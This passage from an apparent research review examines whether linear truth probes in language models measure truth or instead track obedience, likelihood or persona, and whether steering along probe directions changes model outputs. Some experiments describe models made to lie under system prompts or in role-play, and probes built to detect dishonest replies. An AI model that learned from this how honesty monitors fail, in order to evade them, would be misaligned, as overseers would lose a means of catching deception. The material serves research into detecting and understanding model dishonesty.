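Most of the earlier probes score well in the first column, but every one fails at least one of the tests. The compliance test is the most damaging, with eight of the nine rows for earlier probes below chance. The ninth row is for a probe that ranks answers backwards in the first column. In ordinary training data, a true answer is usually also the obedient one, so a probe that measures obedience can appear to measure truth.

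Likelihood is just as easy to confuse with truth. When each answer followed its own prompt, the honest answer was more probable than the lie in 83 percent of pairs, averaged over the characters.

The new probe differs from the one in the second row mainly in one addition to the training data. Both train on plain and negated statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. The new probe also trains on yes-or-no questions that follow a system prompt ordering the wrong answer. For example, the model must answer "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both "Yes" and "No" replies, labelled by the facts. The false reply obeys the system prompt and has more than 99 percent of the probability, so the probe cannot use obedience or likelihood as a proxy for truth.

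Removing the components one at a time shows what each contributes. The original probe on plain statements scored 0.607 with the shared prompt. Reading the end-of-turn token instead of the last word of the statement raised the score to 0.898, and putting the statements into chat format lowered it slightly to 0.885. Adding the forced wrong answers raised it to 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

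The perfect scores on the three tests are less impressive than they look because, as von Klinski and colleagues point out, they built the training data to break those links. The shared-prompt score is more informative, since no character appears in the training data, but that test also makes the obedient answer false, so the same correction raises the score there too. Results from the two Gemma models show how much depends on the model.

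| Training data | Gemma 3, shared prompt | Gemma 3, compliance | Gemma 4, shared prompt | Gemma 4, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements as chat replies | 0.668 | 0.035 | 0.215 | 0.044 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.751 | 0.113 | 0.838 | 0.795 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.595 | 0.625 | 0.171 | 0.990 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.934 | 0.989 | 0.955 | 0.355 |
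| New probe | 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

On Gemma 3, the probe trained on paired replies beats the new probe with the shared prompt. Its training set of almost 130,000 replies also removes a confounder, because the honest and the dishonest reply have the same prompt.

The "Did you lie?" probe fails with the shared prompt, scoring 0.328 on Llama and 0.171 on Gemma 4. On Llama, it passes the likelihood and persona tests but not the compliance test, so obedience could explain the low score. On Gemma 4, it passes all three tests with scores of at least 0.990, so some other property must be involved. The model may be answering the follow-up question in character. A conspiracy theorist who has just called the Moon landing real would believe he had lied. When both answers follow the ordinary assistant's prompt instead, the probe scores 0.991 on Llama, so it can separate the answers when the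 model isn't playing a character.

### Can any probe capture truth in general?

All these failures are empirical, and better training data might fix them. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that a universal truth probe is logically impossible. The argument follows the logician Alfred Tarski, who proved that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own complete definition of truth. Take the sentence

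"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

Whether the probe labels the sentence true or false, the opposite label is correct. The argument doesn't depend on directions or activations, so it also applies to a nonlinear probe.

Scoring truth between 0 and 1 avoids the simplest version of the paradox. "This sentence is not true" can consistently score 0.5, the solution to x = 1 − x. But a sentence stating that its own truth score is below 0.5 has no consistent score, because any score below 0.5 makes it true and any other score makes it false. Jansma also tried the attack on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, fitted to 120 sentences, with an AUROC of 0.98 on 36 others. The probe's scores for the paradoxical sentences followed no clear pattern, although it accurately scored an ordinary self-referring sentence ("This sentence is written in English").

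The proof shows that every probe mislabels at least one English sentence. The contradiction requires a sentence whose truth depends on the probe's own output, so the proof doesn't limit a probe's accuracy on other claims, such as the claim that Riga is in Latvia. Tarski's theorem is consistent with this, because it allows a richer language to define truth for a simpler one that can't describe its own truth. Claims about cities, medicines or company accounts form such a simpler language.

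Jansma's argument that truth probes will never be oracles would also apply to a human fact-checker given the sentence "The fact-checker will mark this sentence false". We don't usually conclude from this that fact-checkers can't check facts. A probe that can abstain, like the three-class probes of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, could decline to label the equivalent sentence about itself. The sentence would then be false, and the probe would have missed a false claim without mislabelling anything. Jansma's conclusion is correct, but it has no bearing on whether a probe's score of 0.95 on factual claims comes from truth, wording, recall or obedience.

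## Whether the model uses the direction the probe finds

Researchers test whether later layers use the direction a probe finds by editing the activations while the model runs and checking whether its answers change.

### Three kinds of intervention

In the formulas below, h is the activation at one layer and token, and v is the direction under test, scaled to length 1. Steering adds a multiple of v:

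h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the size of the push. If the model classifies claims by how far their activations lie along v, a large enough push towards "true" should make it classify false claims as true, and a push the other way should make it classify true claims as false.

Removal, or ablation, subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Because v·v = 1, the edited activation has v·h′ = 0 for every claim. A model that relied only on v could then no longer tell true claims from false ones.

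Patching sets h′ = h_source, the activation at the same place in another run. This shows whether the activation at that layer and token matters, but not which direction in it does. A narrower version copies only the part along v:

h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v

If the model relies on the probe's direction v, copying the activation's component along v from a run on a true claim into a run on a false one should move the model's answer about as far as copying the whole activation.

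A little calculus shows how these tests relate. Let m be the log probability of the answer "true" minus that of "false", and let g be the gradient of m, which lists how fast m changes with each coordinate of h. For small edits, m changes by approximately

- α(g·v) under steering
- −(v·h)(g·v) under removal
- (v·h_source − v·h)(g·v) under patching along v.

The factor g·v measures how strongly later layers respond to the direction, and v·h_source − v·h measures how far apart the two claims lie along it. A probe's AUROC depends on the separation between claims but not on the response, while the effect of steering depends on the response but not on the separation. The model can use v to tell claims apart only if both factors are substantial, and patching along v tests them together.

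All three tests need a comparison with random directions, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model and change its answers. The random edit should also move the activation as far as the real one. A random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it does almost nothing. Removing any probe direction would look important by comparison. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* instead compares directions at strengths that disturb the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

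### Changing true and false judgements

Marks and Tegmark ran the best-known test of this kind in 2023. They gave LLaMA-2 models the same kind of prompt as in their patching experiment, but with statements about Spanish words. They shifted the influential activations at the end of the unlabelled statement along directions from probes trained on other topics. Each shift was the size needed to raise the average false claim's score on that probe to the average true claim's score.

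Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false claims, they report

effect = (D_shifted − D_false)/(D_true − D_false)

and an equivalent ratio for true claims. If D is −0.8 for false claims, 0.8 for true ones and 0.4 for shifted false ones, the effect is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model accepts the shifted false claims as confidently as true ones.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
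|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City facts | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| City facts | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City facts, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City facts, plain and negated | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| City facts, plain and negated | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
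| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The difference of means had the largest effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons that used true and false training claims, including those with claims about numbers. All three kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not indicate which would have the largest effect.

Part of the gap may come from the size of the shift. Under Marks and Tegmark's rule, the difference of means moves the activation by Δ, the full difference between the class averages, while a probe w in any other direction moves it a shorter distance, w·Δ/‖w‖. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the shifts are 2.8 for the difference of means and 2.1 for the logistic regression direction (1, 16). With thousands of coordinates, the shifts can differ much more.

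*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* avoids this problem by fixing the side effect. The study used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and tested a range of directions,

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, scaled to length 1,

where Σ is the covariance within the classes. A small λ gives a direction close to the covariance-corrected probe, and a large λ gives the difference of means. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

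The algebra suggests why. Let w = Σ⁻¹Δ be the corrected probe, and suppose the classes are equally common. The covariance of all the activations together is Σ + ΔΔᵀ/4, and multiplying it by w gives

Δ + Δ(Δ·w)/4 = (1 + Δ·w/4)Δ

Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance gives a multiple of Δ, the average difference between the activations of true and false claims. The weights themselves tilt away from Δ to cancel irrelevant variation. In the earlier example, the multiplication turns the weights (1.25, 17) back into a multiple of (2, 2). A well-fitted probe and a good estimate of the covariance are therefore enough to recover a more promising steering direction.

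Another result in the table weakens the evidence that the shifts changed how the model represents truth. Shifting activations along the difference of means between probable and improbable text, which involves no true or false claims, had an effect of 0.70 on false claims in the 13B model, far more than any truth direction found by logistic regression. Truth and probability have a 0.95 correlation in the Spanish statements, so a shift towards "probable" may look like a shift towards "true". The best truth direction still had a larger effect, 0.85.

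Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that probe and steering directions generally track the total probability the model gives an answer across all its wordings. They built a steering vector for Gemma-3-4B from the difference between correct and wrong answers and applied it to questions about social bias and safety. It favoured whichever answer was already likelier, correct or wrong, whereas a vector for correctness should have favoured the correct answer every time. Their probes also learned to pick correct answers when trained on pairs in which both answers were wrong and only the probabilities differed.

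### Steering summaries

O'Neill and colleagues steered generated text with the probe that detects sentences a source doesn't support. They multiplied the probe's unit vector by a strength α between −60 and 60, and added it to layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B once, as the model began to generate each summary of a news article. They produced 128 summaries at each strength, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each contained a hallucination.

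| α | Summaries with a hallucination | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| +60 | 86% | Below 5% |
| −60 | 35% | 84% |

Pushing activations one way along the probe's direction raised the hallucination rate, and pushing them the other way lowered it but made the summaries very repetitive. A summary that repeats one phrase has little room for invented details, so the model may not have become more faithful to the article. The probe also gives low hallucination scores to repetitive passages in unrelated text, which fits this explanation. The experiment compared the steered model with the unsteered one, so random pushes of length 60 would help show how much of the increase came from general disruption.

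In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) found that steering along truth-probe directions reliably changed models' later behaviour. They count this as meeting one of four proposed criteria for belief, namely that the model uses the representation.

### Perfect detection without control

The direction that detects a property can also be nearly useless for changing it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied how Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and 2,304 residual-stream coordinates, handles questions about things that don't exist. The study used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" and 50 matched questions about real entities. A linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, yet the model made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented entities.

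Some of this separation comes from the names themselves. The norm of the name's input embedding, before the model has computed anything, separated real from invented entities with 83 percent accuracy. Galeone and colleagues argue that the names don't explain all of the separation, because one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

They then compared three directions:

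- The difference of means between activations for invented and real entities. It detected invented entities perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more.
- A hand-picked detection direction. The matrix that produces the model's output has one row per token, and adding a token's row to the activation makes that token likelier. The researchers averaged the rows for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". This direction also detected invented entities almost perfectly, and adding it cut fabrication from about 70 to 40 percent.
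- A refusal direction, built the same way from tokens such as "No" and "cannot" minus tokens such as "Yes" and "The". As a detector, its AUROC was only about 0.7.

Both detection directions separated the groups almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was 0.11. The hand-picked detection direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction, and the difference of means had a cosine of −0.06 with it. The cosine between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically has an absolute value of about 0.02.

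Galeone and colleagues found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 between the hand-picked detection and refusal directions in four models from three families. They treat this consistency as evidence that the small positive value isn't an artefact of token choice. But they used the same word lists for every model, and the lists overlap. "I" is on the favoured side of both lists, "The" is on the other side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. One list has five tokens on each side and the other has four, so the net overlap adds 0.05 to the dot product. If the rows were perpendicular and equally long, the shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.05/√(0.4 × 0.5), or 0.11. The −0.06 cosine doesn't have this problem, and it supports the main conclusion that the detection and refusal directions are far from aligned.

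They also removed the hand-picked detection direction from the activation at layer 25. The model still predicted "Nor", the start of "Norlandia", with almost unchanged probability. This is a weak test of whether the model uses the direction, because the edit can't affect earlier layers and a reply that starts with "Norlandia" could still go on to say that no such country exists.

To combine detection and control, they rotated the detection direction towards the refusal direction by an angle θ:

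d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_refuse⊥

Here d_refuse⊥ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction, rescaled to length 1. At 15 degrees, the combined direction is 0.97 times the detection direction plus 0.26 times d_refuse⊥. The table gives results on new questions with α = 15.

| Questions | Number | Refused without steering | Refused with the rotated direction |
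|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names | 30 | 40% | 73% |
| Plausible inventions, such as "the Treaty of Valmora" | 30 | 13% | 60% |
| Real entities | 55 | 0% | 2% |

Steering with the rotated direction clearly works, but the rotation may not be the reason. In a preliminary test on 20 easier invented entities, the model refused 60 percent without steering, 85 percent when steered with the unrotated detection direction, and 90 percent when that direction was rotated by 15 degrees, a difference of one question between the last two. Steering with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction gave 80 percent. The held-out test didn't include the unrotated direction, so it doesn't measure how much the rotation added.

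Steering towards "unknown" also works better when the model is uncertain. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steering raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points on trivia questions where the model's wrong answers varied, but by only 2 to 5 points where it repeated the same wrong answer.

### When one direction does both jobs

Galeone and colleagues contrast hallucination with output format. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, Gemma 2 2B always wrapped its reply in code-block marks. The researchers subtracted the output matrix row for the opening mark from the row for the opening brace of clean JSON. The resulting direction separated the two formats with an AUROC of about 1. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the marks from every reply, though the added vector was only 0.6 percent as long as the activation. None of 100 random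 directions did this. Patching in activations from a run that produced clean JSON also removed the marks in all ten attempts.

This case is easier because the behaviour depends on one token, and the direction raises one candidate for that token over the other almost by construction. Even so, the difference of means between activations for the two formats was nearly perpendicular to the direction that worked. Galeone and colleagues therefore reject using a cosine to predict whether steering will succeed. Like Gemma, Llama 3.2 1B has near-perpendicular directions for invented entities, but it refuses every question about them without steering.

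### A scholar from 1500

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested removal on models playing a role. When asked to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models accepted 41 to 89 percent of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6 percent normally. The truth probes' scores for these claims also moved towards "true", so it looks as if the models had taken on the scholar's beliefs.

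Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13 percent. For example, if the persona raised acceptance from 5 to 65 percent, a 13 percent reduction would leave it at about 57 percent. Ghosh also fitted a truth probe at the position where the model gives its answer. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1 to 18 percent of the persona's effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

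Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect holds across these four families but less sure of the mechanism. He tested only linear probes, and the result shows that these directions account for little of the persona's effect by themselves. The model may still represent the scholar's beliefs in other directions, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

### Why many directions classify equally well

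A probe's weights are partly arbitrary when it is trained on fewer claims than the activations have coordinates. With n claims and d coordinates, at least d − n independent directions are perpendicular to every training activation, and adding any of them to the probe's weight vector leaves every training score unchanged. Di Cicco used 444 programming tasks and activations with 2,560 coordinates, which leaves at least 2,116 such directions. A penalty on long weight vectors picks one solution, but it doesn't measure which one the model uses.

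More data doesn't guarantee that a probe finds the direction the model uses, because a model can store the same information more than once. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and both equal 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones. Probes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all have an AUROC of 1, although the first two directions are perpendicular. If later layers read only the second coordinate, the model uses the information, but not through the direction (1, 0). A probe with those weights still separates true claims from false ones perfectly, but steering along its direction or removing it doesn't change the model's output.

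Real activations show the same redundancy. For example, Galeone and colleagues' two detectors are nearly perpendicular, and a city-specific direction remained after Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P.

### Why a failed intervention isn't proof

Redundancy can also hide a direction that the model does use. In the same two-coordinate example, suppose that later layers add the coordinates and the model answers "true" if the sum is positive. Removing the first coordinate halves the sum but doesn't change its sign, so every answer stays the same. Steering can change the answer, since adding more than 2 to the first coordinate of a false claim makes the sum positive. But it also creates activations such as (2, −1), which never occur naturally, so the changed answer may show how the model reacts to unusual activations rather than how it normally works.

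Later layers may also undo an edit. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering with probe weights at a single layer didn't change a model's behaviour. The effect appeared at that layer but faded over the next few layers. When a range of layers was steered, the effect lasted to the output.

The strength of the push also matters, and the strength needed differs between models. To make the models fabricate, Galeone and colleagues needed an α of 15 for Gemma 2 2B, 5 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and −1 for Llama 3.2 1B. In magnitude, these are 21, 2 and 6 percent of the typical activation length. Using a single strength for all three models could easily have produced a false negative.

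Patching can help when a probe's direction fails, because it doesn't require guessing the right direction. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied trivia questions that models answered wrongly, although the first token of the right answer was often decodable from the middle layers. For facts that a model got right with one prompt format and wrong with another, they copied activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the residual stream, or the feedforward outputs of late layers, transferred support for the right answer. As a control, they used activations from different facts.

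They also edited the final activation, raising its component along the right answer's output row to the level typical of successful answers. In most models, this gave the right first token the highest score in most of the failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, so an edit that corrects the first token may not correct the claim.
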